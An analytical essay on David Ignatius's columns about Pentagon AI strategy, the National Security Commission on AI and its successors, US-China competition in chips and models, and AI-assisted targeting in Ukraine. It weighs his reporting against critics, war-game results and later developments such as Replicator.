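# David Ignatius on Pentagon AI strategy and the National Security Commission on AI

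## David Ignatius and the institutions he wrote about

David Ignatius is a columnist and associate editor at The Washington Post who covers foreign affairs, intelligence and defense. Since at least 2016 he has followed the Pentagon's efforts to bring artificial intelligence into the armed services. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Ignatius has mostly been unhappy with what he found. He argues that nobody in Washington directs the technological competition with China, and that the Pentagon remains committed to legacy systems, the aircraft carriers and crewed fighter jets that dominate its budget. He also worries that the military has come to depend on engineers and companies it does not control.

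Over the same years, the government set up several bodies to deal with these problems. The best known is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created it in 2018, and it published its final report in March 2021.

### The columnist and his method

Ignatius was a reporter and editor for two decades before he had a column. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, he joined The Wall Street Journal in 1976 to cover the steel industry, and from 1978 he covered the Justice Department, the CIA and the Senate from Washington. He then spent three years as a Middle East correspondent. According to the Aspen Security Forum, he moved to the Post in 1986, began his column in 1998 and has written twelve spy novels. His father, Paul Ignatius, was secretary of the Navy in the late 1960s.

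Ignatius described how he works in an interview with The Armenian Mirror-Spectator, *David Ignatius Has His Ear to the Ground in Washington's Foreign Policy* (2023). He said that he is an opinion columnist who does not often have strong opinions and is "much more driven by reporting", and that each column should tell readers something they did not know. He sometimes withholds a source's name, and he expects readers to trust him when he says the person is at the top level of the Pentagon.

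Ignatius quotes other people heavily in his AI columns. In a typical one from November 2018, the author Amy Webb complains that AI has "no quarterback," and Ashton Carter, a former defense secretary, suggests an "AI Czar." Readers have to look for Ignatius's own view in the sentences between the quotations and in the closing paragraphs, where he is often more tentative than the people he quotes.

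His main texts on the subject are Washington Post columns and one public interview. The Post syndicates the column, so other newspapers often carry the same text under a different headline.

- Early 2016, *U.S. military looks to go high-tech to deter Russia, China*: an interview with Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, and General Paul Selva about robot weapons.
- August 2018, *China mastering cyber tech while we build carriers*: a report from the Aspen Strategy Group, a yearly meeting of current and former security officials and a few journalists.
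- November 2018, *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S.*: the lack of a national AI policy.
- January 2019, *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*: the Pentagon's approach to Silicon Valley after Google's employees rebelled against a military contract.
- May 2020, *Think we have military primacy over China?*: an admiring account of *The Kill Chain*, a book by the former Senate aide Christian Brose. The title refers to the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result.
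- September 2022, *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?*: a privately funded successor to the NSCAI's report.
- December 2022, *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*: the first half of a two-part report, from Kyiv, on algorithmic warfare, the use of software and AI to combine sensor data, identify targets and guide commanders' choices.
- December 2022, *A "Good" War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening*: the second half, from a training camp for Ukrainian recruits in Britain.
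- May 2024, an interview for the Washington AI Network podcast, recorded before an audience: satellites, Ukraine and the risks of relying on entrepreneurs.
- July 2025, *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide*: AI and espionage, with the CIA rather than the Pentagon as the laggard.

The texts in this list mention the commission in November 2018, when Ignatius called it "just a concept", and not again until September 2022, after it had closed. None of them is mainly about the 2021 report, and none discusses the office that now runs the Pentagon's AI work.

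### From the Defense Innovation Board to the CDAO

The Defense Innovation Board is the oldest of the relevant bodies. Carter set it up in 2016, while he was defense secretary, to get advice on technology from people outside the military. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it and went on to advise Carter's successor, Jim Mattis, as the Press Herald noted. In October 2018 the board began drafting ethical principles for military AI. An early result, described in Ignatius's January 2019 column, was a sometimes sharp discussion at Harvard between Pentagon officials and about a dozen AI experts, some of them strong critics of the military. The board has only an advisory role, so the secretary of defense was free to adopt or ignore whatever it drafted. It was still operating in 2022.

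Robert Work started Project Maven in April 2017, when he was deputy secretary of defense, to have software search drone footage for objects of interest, which analysts had been doing by eye. Ignatius gives the example of a Russian T-72 tank, which an algorithm learns to recognize in an aerial image much as other software recognizes a face. Google, at first the leading contractor, pulled out in 2018 after its employees protested, but the program continued with other companies. By late 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, supervised it. Michael Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven's descendant, the Maven Smart System, helped choose targets in the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

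While Maven dealt with one kind of data, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had the wider job of speeding the use of AI across all the armed services. Ignatius wrote in a November 2018 column that the center had been approved that April. Patrick Shanahan, who had succeeded Work as deputy secretary, signed the order creating it in June. The center was also responsible for ethics and AI safety, which Jonathan Moreno (2018), writing in Breaking Defense, saw as part of the military's response to Silicon Valley after Google left Maven. Unlike the board, the JAIC was inside the Pentagon and had its own staff and budget. The budget was small for a department then spending close to $700 billion a year. Ignatius reported a plan to spend $1.75 billion over six years, or about $290 million a year, and added that critics expected this to fall far short of what was needed.

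Congress created the NSCAI in the summer of 2018 through the annual defense bill. *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, in The Cipher Brief, quotes the law, which directed the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary" to advance AI for national security and defense. Schmidt became chair and Work vice chair. According to the NSCAI's own list of its fifteen members, twelve were chosen through congressional committees, two by Mattis and one by the commerce secretary. The technology industry was strongly represented, with members including Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle.

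The commission worked for two years. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, recalled in his *Letter from the Executive Director* that federal agencies lent it civilian and military staff and gave it classified briefings. Its report to Congress and the White House ran to about 750 pages, according to Axios in *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). But the NSCAI could only make recommendations, which Congress, the president or the Pentagon would have to carry out. It had no authority to buy software, reorganize an office or give a commander an order. It could recommend that others appoint a quarterback, a job Webb thought nobody held, but it could not do that job itself.

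When the commission closed in 2021, its leadership largely continued the work outside government. Schmidt founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which he chairs. Bajraktari became its president and chief executive, and held that title when he moderated *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), an event at the think tank FDD. Mac Thornberry, the Republican congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission, was one of four advisers on the report that Ignatius covered in September 2022. Unlike the commission, the SCSP has no mandate from Congress and no official standing, though the overlap in people makes the two easy to confuse.

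The JAIC's successor is a government office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Kathleen Hicks, by then deputy secretary, ordered its creation in December 2021 to put data, software and AI under one official who answered directly to the deputy secretary. The CDAO began work in February 2022 and absorbed the JAIC, the Pentagon's chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers. Like the JAIC, it can run projects and spend money. It was still trying to spread AI to more users in 2026, when AFCEA, a defense electronics association, published *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*.

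### The charge of deference

The same few people appear repeatedly in both this history and Ignatius's columns. Work explained the Pentagon's robot weapons to Ignatius in 2016 and started Maven in 2017. He appeared in the November 2018 column as a former official calling for a national effort, and then helped lead the commission. Schmidt chaired the board, the commission and the SCSP, and gave Ignatius an interview about the SCSP. It is fair to ask how far to trust a columnist who depends on such people, and his critics have asked a version of that question for years.

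Melvin Goodman, who spent decades at the CIA, has called Ignatius the mainstream media's apologist for the agency. His examples included Ignatius's objections to the Obama administration's investigation of the CIA's role in torture. The journalist Glenn Greenwald has made similar criticisms. Goodman returned to the subject in the CounterPunch article *The Washington Post's David Ignatius Underestimates Xi Jinping* (2026), where he wrote that journalists, "particularly Ignatius", had become "beholden to official sources". The article offers little evidence for this, quoting one sentence by Ignatius, on the relative strength of China and America, and spending much of its length on the Post's editorials and Donald Trump. An earlier CounterPunch article, *The Washington Post's Ignatius, Always Optimistic on Trump's "Peace" Plans* (2025), is more specific, accusing him of repeatedly echoing official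 optimism about negotiations, most recently over Ukraine. Neither article discusses AI.

Ignatius has also criticized the institutions he wrote about. He objected to the Bush administration's "enhanced interrogation techniques". He supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq but later said he wished he had some of those columns back. His July 2025 column criticizes the CIA. It recounts how the agency communicated with its agents through fake hobby and news websites, how Iran discovered them, and how the agency's networks in Iran and China were largely destroyed between 2010 and 2012. One former officer compares the agency to a sarcophagus, and Ignatius concludes that it needs "an entirely new tool kit".

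The backgrounds of the critics in that column matter, though. Most are former intelligence or military officers, and several now run or work for companies that sell the new tools. Ignatius acknowledges this, and he had spent months looking at nearly a dozen such start-ups.

The Pentagon columns follow much the same pattern. Ignatius complains about the Pentagon's inertia throughout, and any deference he shows is to reformers who have left government or sit on its advisory boards, and who often have a professional or financial interest in the change they recommend. In May 2020 he endorsed Brose's case for replacing a few expensive weapons with many cheap autonomous ones. Brose by then worked for Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, but Ignatius introduced him only as a former Senate staff director and adviser to John McCain. The Kyiv report relies heavily on a demonstration by the data-analysis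 company Palantir, approved by its chief executive. Ignatius disclosed the approval and gave space to Palantir's critics, but *The market for battlefield intelligence* (2022), a blog post that recommended the column, still said it "reads partly like an ad from Palantir".

The 2024 interview took place at the SCSP's own AI Expo, where Ignatius was the first guest. Washington AI Network's *Washington Post Columnist David Ignatius Live at the AI Expo* (2024) mentions that audience members received copies of his new novel. He told them he knew nobody who took national security technology more seriously than Schmidt. He had been less enthusiastic two years earlier in his column on Schmidt's report, where he relayed the objection that Schmidt was promoting his own industry's interests and acknowledged that the report's scenarios might overstate China's advantage.

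Ignatius has described the problem better than his critics have. In the Mirror-Spectator interview he spoke of "the danger of writing for your sources", meaning that a columnist may take up the narrow questions his sources are working on and forget to ask larger ones, as well as try to keep them happy. During the Iraq and Afghanistan years, he said, it was easy to report a general's new three-point plan and harder to ask whether the whole approach made sense. He thought the big mistakes were "just in the air that you are all breathing in common". Among the people he met in Aspen in 2018, one shared assumption was probably that China was about to dominate the future of warfare. More interviews with the same circle would not have tested it.

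Ignatius described Google's Project Maven contract in two different ways, which shows how much a columnist's description can depend on whose account he adopts. In January 2019 he called the work "nonlethal monitoring of surveillance videos", which is close to Google's assurance that it was for non-offensive uses. In December 2022 he wrote that Google's engineers had protested about "writing targeting algorithms", which is closer to how the protesters would have described it.

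## Whether the United States needs central direction to compete with China in AI

Ignatius made most of his case about national leadership in AI in two columns in 2018. Ignatius wrote the August one from the Aspen Strategy Group's meeting. His November column came from an Election Day conference that the AI company SparkCognition sponsored. People at both events talked of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened Washington into spending heavily on science in the late 1950s. The argument is spread over several speakers, but it comes down to four steps:

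1. China's government directs money, talent and data toward AI.
2. American strengths are scattered among companies and agencies, and nobody is in charge.
3. The country that leads in AI will have the advantage in war and in the economy.
4. So the United States needs a national plan and a leader with the authority to carry it out.

Most of the claims about China came from people Ignatius quoted. Webb called China "the OPEC of data" because the state records so much of what its citizens do, in the structured form that machines learn from, and can commandeer companies when it wants to. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, said that China had a national strategy and was executing it. Ignatius himself wrote in August that Chinese companies had won an object-detection competition two years running.

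Ignatius found that little of the American effort existed except on paper. The commission was still a concept, and critics thought the JAIC's budget was far too small. Carter suggested an AI czar, the quarterback Webb found missing, because he thought no agency or White House office had the power to coordinate anything as complicated as the Manhattan Project or the race to the moon. Robert Work had a more modest idea, a part-time "training corps" like the National Guard. The Pentagon would pay for members' advanced technical education, and in return they would serve two days a month and two weeks a year. They would keep their jobs at Google or Microsoft unless they were called up in a national emergency.

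Ignatius did not quite endorse the idea of a czar. He himself wrote that mobilizing the country this way takes political vision, which both parties lacked, and he suggested that voters judge the 2020 presidential candidates by how they would meet the challenge. That is a looser claim than Carter's. A president's interest in AI could make a czar unnecessary, and a czar would achieve little without it.

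### What the commission recommended

A year later the commission existed and had issued an interim report. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intel* (2019) welcomed it as a milestone toward "a true national strategy" and listed its five areas of work: research spending, military and intelligence uses, talent, protection of American technical advantages, and cooperation with other countries.

The NSCAI's final report of March 2021 was much blunter. Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter as chair and vice chair, "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." According to the report's executive summary, China had the means and the ambition to overtake the United States within a decade "if current trends do not change".

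The commissioners agreed with Webb that nobody was in charge. In the NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they counted at least five White House bodies with some responsibility for technology, including the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. None of these bodies could settle a dispute among the others. The commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, with a new presidential assistant to run it day to day.

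The NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* includes a draft executive order for the council. The council would have sixteen named members, including the secretaries of state, defense and commerce. It would write a National Technology Strategy within a year, renew it annually, and "synchronize budgets and strategies" with the White House budget office. But the draft also barred it from interfering with existing lines of authority in the departments. The council could have embarrassed a defense secretary who ignored the strategy, but not overruled one. This is much weaker than the Manhattan Project. The commissioners intended that, and wrote that they were not calling for a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

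Schmidt and Work considered the shortage of skilled people the government's most conspicuous weakness in AI. According to Federal News Network, the commission proposed a degree-granting Digital Service Academy, modeled on the military academies, whose graduates would owe the government five years of civilian service. The commission also wanted to make it easier for skilled workers to immigrate.

Work's training corps also reappeared in the NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, as a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps. Its members would work at least 38 days a year, which matches the two days a month plus two weeks a year in Work's 2018 proposal. Both versions copied the standard terms of the military reserve, so the match doesn't show that the commission took the idea from Work, though it may have, since he was its vice chair. The purpose of the corps did change. Work wanted a pool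 of trained people whom the Pentagon could call up in an emergency, while the commission's reservists would advise, teach and write software across the whole government.

The spending figures were large:

- $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026, which the commission wanted to reach by doubling the budget annually.
- $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).
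- Perhaps $35 billion to revive chip manufacturing in the United States.

Schmidt and Work called the research money a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They argued for the chip money by pointing out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made most of the world's cutting-edge chips. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology, partly by coordinating with allies on export controls for chipmaking equipment.

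Finally, the Pentagon was to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines this as a force that has basic digital literacy and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout its training, exercises and operations. By the end of 2021, the Pentagon was supposed to set performance goals for getting there and define the architecture of a network that all the services could share.

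### Autonomous weapons

In August 2018 Ignatius praised a paper by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, warning that AI weapons would have accidents and bring new risks of "loss of control". The commission took the danger seriously but thought existing safeguards could handle most of it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners judged that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and if a human commander or operator authorizes their use. They trusted the Pentagon's procedures to ensure this, saw little evidence that rivals had equivalent ones, and opposed a global ban.

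The commission made an exception for nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize their use, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. It admitted that nobody could verify such a pledge. Yet Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, reported that the commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly because Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones".

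The two positions can be reconciled. No country gains much from letting software start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has a reason to keep its word without inspections, whereas a country that secretly kept its autonomous weapons after a ban might gain a lot. Klare also traced the report's warnings about accidental escalation to arms control experts who had met with commission representatives in November 2020, and found that the commission had taken up all their recommendations in some form.

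### "What Does Losing Look Like?"

In September 2022 the commission's private successor, SCSP, published *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*. Ignatius quoted at length from its section "What Does Losing Look Like?", which describes a future in which China captures trillions of dollars from new technologies, draws American allies into its orbit, annexes Taiwan and cuts off the supply of microelectronics.

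Mac Thornberry, one of the report's advisers, told Ignatius, "If we continue on the current path, we lose." Congress had just passed the Chips and Science Act to subsidize semiconductor production, but Schmidt thought it would not be enough, saying, "China has a Chips Act every year."

The complaint about leadership had barely changed since 2018. SCSP wrote in *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, the report's first chapter, that the country still had "no process or person responsible for achieving technology advantage". The group added the argument that Washington had almost missed the strategic importance of microelectronics, 5G and AI because nobody was responsible for spotting such technologies and making sure there was a plan to build them.

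Ignatius was less sure than his sources that America was losing. China's growth was slowing, he wrote, its population was aging, and its government had shaken the technology sector with badly planned interventions. The last point conflicts with his 2018 columns, which had presented the state's power to command companies as purely an advantage. He concluded that whether America was losing was "hard to say", and that the report was valuable because it showed how serious the consequences of being wrong would be. Like the case for buying insurance, this argument can justify spending money even if China is behind, but how much to spend depends on the odds of losing, which a list of possible disasters doesn't help estimate.

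### Who gains from the alarm

In that column, Ignatius relayed critics' objection that government funding would subsidize technology companies that were already very profitable. Schmidt's investments made the charge of self-interest plausible. Northrop (2022) reported in *The Bridge Builder* that Schmidt still held about $5.3 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent, and sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, an AI contractor to the military. At a commission conference in 2019, he moderated a panel with the JAIC's director and a senior Google executive. The audience laughed when he said that he worked "with, and for, both of them" and wanted to disclose his conflict of interest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued the commission for its records, and the center's lawyer, John Davisson, complained of how hard the commission had tried to work behind closed doors.

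The SCSP told Northrop that the commissioners had generally avoided discussing individual companies and would recuse themselves where they saw a conflict. She found no evidence that the government had given special treatment to companies in which Schmidt had invested. But recusal is designed for contracts, and the commission advised on national policy, so its members had no obvious decision to recuse themselves from. For example, it recommended a national research infrastructure that would include cloud computing, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell cloud computing.

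The SCSP report replied to the charge by saying that the investments would benefit all Americans, by sharpening the country's competitive edge and protecting free societies. That could well be true, since a subsidy can be good for both the country and Google. But people who stand to gain may still overestimate the threat, perhaps sincerely. Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher on Chinese AI, told Northrop that there was "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities". He thought the United States had an enduring lead.

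Ignatius had his own, more distant conflict of interest, because Amazon's Andy Jassy sat on the commission while Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, owned The Washington Post. The September 2022 column mentions the commission and names Google as a company that subsidies might enrich, but does not mention Amazon. There is no sign that the Post's ownership influenced him, and he wrote little about the commission. His warmth toward Schmidt is easier to document. When he praised Schmidt at the May 2024 expo, he also called the invitation "an honor for me as a journalist", according to Washington AI Network's transcript.

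### Whether it is a race at all

Other critics objected to describing AI competition between the two countries as a race. Pascal and Hwang (2019) responded to the commission's interim report in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They described machine learning as a toolbox for tasks ranging from recognizing objects to composing symphonies, and questioned what it would mean for a country to win at it. They expected AI to make only incremental improvements to existing weapons for the foreseeable future. They also feared that treating AI as a race would hinder useful cooperation, such as talks with China on nuclear command and control.

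Their practical differences with the commission were smaller than the title suggests. They agreed that American leadership was imperative and complained mainly that the commission's own proposals for dialogue had received too little attention. The final report again proposed regular talks with China and dropped Carter's analogy, stating that competition in AI is not like the race to the moon.

Ding's 2022 prediction that AI would not have a huge impact on security or economics within ten years already looks wrong. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) mentions confirmed uses of AI in American military operations in Venezuela and Iran, and an American AI company worth five trillion dollars. Pascal and Hwang's question about the finish line has held up better. AI has become important to military and economic power, but this does not show that a lead of a few months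 over China decides anything.

### What Washington adopted

Northrop reported that 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission had become law by June 2022. That count shows that Congress was listening, but it doesn't measure how much the provisions mattered. She also found that the report had heavily influenced the China competition bill then in negotiation, which became the Chips and Science Act that August. Congress set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing incentives, slightly more than Schmidt and Work had asked for.

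Export controls can be credited only partly to the commission. It recommended stronger ones, but Washington was already limiting China's access to chipmaking equipment when the report came out, as Axios noted at the time.

The council did worse. Eighteen months after the commission proposed it, the SCSP was still looking for a responsible "process or person". In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, did name an "AI and crypto czar", the investor David Sacks. But Sacks was a White House adviser without a department of his own, so his role was quite different from what Carter had in mind.

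The complaint continued after the appointment. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council's commission on AI concluded that the country needed "an enduring national AI strategy", more federal research money and immigration reform. Its members included people from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. The 2021 report had made similar recommendations, and the commission that produced it had a similar membership.

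### The competition in late 2026

Halfway through the commission's decade, China has not overtaken the United States, and it trails far behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment, worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use, and then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips would fill the buildings. Their estimate is the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power as that estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range.

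Comparing two sites is a crude way to compare two countries, and Cottier and Bye thought that two other Chinese data centers might match or slightly exceed Horinger. But chip production also suggests that the United States is ahead. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, and they blamed export controls for much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's chips to increase their lead in computing per gigabyte of memory.

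The race is much closer in models. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put the American lead at three to six months, stretching to nine as new restrictions took hold. He explained that Chinese companies had stayed so close with so few chips of their own by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others in data centers just outside China, and training their models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 Washington and the American labs moved to block all three practices. The third complicates Webb's comparison with OPEC, because China was importing some of its most valuable training data from the United States.

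China's clearest advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, described a vast expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap. The 2018 columns' picture of a state that plans ahead and builds fits this expansion rather well.

The American lead, by contrast, owes little to central direction. Private companies designed the chips and built Colossus 2 while successive commissions lamented the lack of a national strategy. The government's most visible contribution has been to restrict what China can buy. That required central authority, but Washington could use export rules without creating the council that the NSCAI wanted. The commission's warning was conditional on trends continuing, so America's lead in 2026 doesn't refute it. But that lead is evidence against the stronger claim that the country could not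 stay ahead until somebody was in charge.

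## Why the Pentagon is slow to adopt AI, and what Ukraine showed

America's lead in chips and models helps its armed forces only if they use the technology, and Ignatius has long doubted that they would. He gave his reasons in a May 2020 Washington Post column about Christian Brose's book *The Kill Chain*. Brose expected China to disable American satellites early in a war and hit American bases in Guam and Japan with missiles. Aircraft carriers would have to sail out of range, and F-35 fighters could not reach their targets once China had shot down their refueling tankers. In a decade of war games against China, Brose wrote, the United States had "lost almost every single time."

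Ignatius blamed the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI on "bureaucratic inertia compounded by entrenched interests", not on a lack of money or technology. The Pentagon was good at doing what it had done before, and Congress insisted that it continue. When Jim Mattis and the Navy secretary, Richard Spencer, tried to retire an aircraft carrier in 2019, Congress refused. The F-35 has parts built in every state, which Brose attributed to political expediency. The Pentagon's attempts to innovate could also go badly. The Army spent $18 billion on Future Combat Systems, a program meant to coordinate modern weapons that Ignatius judged less agile than a PlayStation.

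According to a 2021 review by T. X. Hammes of the National Defense University, Brose proposed setting aside 5% of the military budget, almost $40 billion, for innovation to get the cheap autonomous weapons he wanted. Hammes thought Brose's book well worth reading but pointed out that it had no plan for changing the incentives that lead Congress to protect old weapons. Ignatius's column has no such plan either. He concluded that the country lacked the will to change, which is hard to reconcile with his own diagnosis, because a member of Congress with an F-35 supplier in the district has a strong incentive to resist change.

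### What the cheap weapons cost

Ignatius supported Brose's case with two price comparisons. The Valkyrie, an uncrewed Air Force jet, cost about 45 times less than an F-35, which was then roughly $80 million to $100 million, depending on the version. That ratio implies a price of about $2 million for a Valkyrie. The Orca, a large uncrewed submarine, supposedly cost 300 times less than a $3.2 billion Virginia-class attack submarine, or about $10.7 million.

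The Orca figure has not held up. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found the program at least $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate and at least three years late. Those numbers imply a total of about $620 million, or $124 million for each of the five boats on order, which lowers the ratio from 300 to about 26. The total includes development costs, so later boats should be cheaper. But the original comparison used the known price of an established weapon and the hoped-for price of a new one, which nearly always favors the new weapon.

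The weapons also do different jobs. The Navy wanted the Orca mainly for laying mines. Ignatius called the Valkyrie "nearly as capable as a fighter", but it flies slower than sound and carries a much smaller load than an F-35. Forty-five Valkyries may well be worth more than one F-35 in some battles, but that doesn't follow from the price ratio alone.

### Losing the war games

The war games Brose had in mind are largely classified, so outsiders cannot check his count. The best public comparison is *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In it, Cancian and Heginbotham described 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most runs.

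They suffered heavy losses. In most runs, according to the full CSIS report, the US Navy lost two carriers and more than a dozen other surface ships. American aircraft losses averaged 283 in the base scenario and ranged from 90 to 774 across all runs. Chinese missiles destroyed many of the planes on the ground in Japan. China won outright when nobody came to Taiwan's aid, and also in a scenario the designers tilted in China's favor to find out what a Chinese victory would require.

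The CSIS team could only make informed guesses about why the classified games turned out worse. Many cover only the first few days of a war, when American forces are weakest. Some use worst-case assumptions to expose flaws in a plan. David Ochmanek, an experienced war-gamer at RAND, said that even games the United States loses do not necessarily reflect how a real war would unfold. So Brose's count may be accurate without showing that America would lose a war.

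The CSIS results also complicate his list of weapons to buy. Carriers and forward bases did about as badly as he feared, but the biggest threat to the invasion fleet came from long-range anti-ship missiles launched by crewed bombers and fighters. Bombers are among the Air Force's most established types of weapon. The games strongly support buying more missiles, but offer less support for replacing the aircraft that carry them.

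### The targeting cycle in Kyiv

Brose's kill chain was mostly a plan when Ignatius wrote about it. In December 2022 he went to Kyiv and saw a version of one. Two Ukrainian officers and a technician showed him Palantir's software on a laptop, with a digital map of the front at Bakhmut. Ignatius described a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. A Palantir tool called MetaConstellation shows which commercial satellite data exist for an area. They include ordinary photographs, radar images that penetrate cloud, and thermal images that register artillery fire.
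2. The software places this data on the map together with other intelligence, such as a Ukrainian spy's photograph of a Russian tank behind a picket fence.
3. An officer uses a targeting program to choose a missile, artillery piece or armed drone for the strike.
4. Drones check the result.
5. The damage assessment goes back into the system to improve its predictions.

Palantir estimated that about 40 commercial satellites would pass over Kherson in a day, and it could draw on 306 if necessary. Soldiers could use tablets to request more coverage. Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, carried the data to and from the front.

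Ignatius made clear that this was a demonstration. The Ukrainian version used a limited set of sensors and AI tools, partly because of secrecy rules. NATO countries ran a larger system outside Ukraine that processed classified data and sent enemy locations to Ukrainian commanders. Ignatius described that system but did not report seeing it at work. He thought it a "near certainty" that the larger system was behind Ukrainian strikes on Russian command posts and supply depots. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, wrote to him that the electronic kill chain had been especially useful in recapturing Kherson and other regions.

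The American part of the story bears more directly on Pentagon inertia. In the second half of the report, *A "Good" War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening*, Ignatius wrote that Palantir developed its software after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to help the CIA combine its data. The Army began working with Palantir and other companies in 2018, when Mark Milley was its chief of staff and could not easily find out which units were ready to fight. Their program, Army Vantage, brought together scattered records of soldiers' skills, weapons and ammunition, so the Army could answer questions in seconds that had previously taken weeks.

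The Army then tried out algorithmic warfare with the 82nd Airborne Division, which Christopher Donahue commanded in 2020, and with the corps above it, under Michael Kurilla. By the time Russia invaded Ukraine, Donahue had taken over the corps, which moved its forward headquarters to Germany. Kurilla went on to lead Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and made it a test bed for new technology.

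Project Maven had changed as well. Companies now competed to build the most accurate models for detecting weapons in particular conditions, such as under snowy fir trees, and the government picked a new set of models every month. Ignatius called this a revolution for a department whose weapons usually last 30 years. It is also a counterexample to his 2020 column, because the Pentagon had changed quickly in peacetime, at least where it was buying software and did not have to retire anything to make room for it.

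### What Ignatius inferred

Ignatius drew two conclusions that went far beyond the demonstration. He wrote that with these systems helping brave Ukrainian troops, the Russians "probably cannot win this war," and that China should "think twice" about attacking Taiwan.

He never defined winning, which makes the first prediction hard to score. Two and a half years later, Russia was still fighting and had not conquered Ukraine, so in a narrow sense the prediction still held. His reason for it has held up less well. He thought that Ukraine had the upper hand in the digital war and that Russia's attempts to build similar tools had met "little success". But *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the Army War College, cites about 2,800 Russian strikes through mid-2024 with the Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target. Each Lancet cost at most $35,000, so the drones used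 in those strikes cost less than $100 million in total, about the price of one F-35. They often destroyed equipment worth millions of dollars apiece.

In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) objected to the whole approach, arguing that armies which treat the enemy as a list of targets become efficient at striking it and can mistake this for progress toward winning. They asked why, if the method worked as advertised, it had not already caused Russia's defenses to collapse. They thought that targeting played only a supporting role in Ukraine against an army that relied on mass. That may be too harsh, since holding off a larger country is an achievement for a smaller one. But their argument does count against the claim by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, which Ignatius quoted, that such software was like having tactical nuclear weapons against an enemy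 without them.

Ignatius never suggested that software had replaced soldiers. He opened the second half of the report in the freezing practice trenches of the British training camp and noted that the digital battlefield "has not supplanted the real one." By June 2024 he had also found "a catch" in the technology. Both sides were jamming so many signals that weapons needed onboard AI to find targets on their own.

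China has not attacked Taiwan, but nobody outside Beijing knows whether targeting software had anything to do with that. Ukraine is also a poor comparison for Taiwan because Ukraine could receive weapons overland. In the CSIS games, Chinese forces surrounded the island so tightly that no cargo ship got through. Targeting data could cross a blockade more easily than artillery shells if the satellites kept working, but Brose expected China to disable them at once.

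### Replicator

In his June 2024 Washington Post column, *The Pentagon is learning how to change at the speed of war*, Ignatius reported "a flicker of good news" for reformers. Every service was experimenting with uncrewed weapons, and he credited the war in Ukraine with forcing the change. His best example was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks had announced in August 2023. Its goal was to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, across several domains such as air and sea.

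Going by public information, Replicator missed that goal. The exact number fielded is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that it seemed to be only in the hundreds by August 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025), the program's former director had said that thousands more were under contract and still in production when he left that summer. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command.

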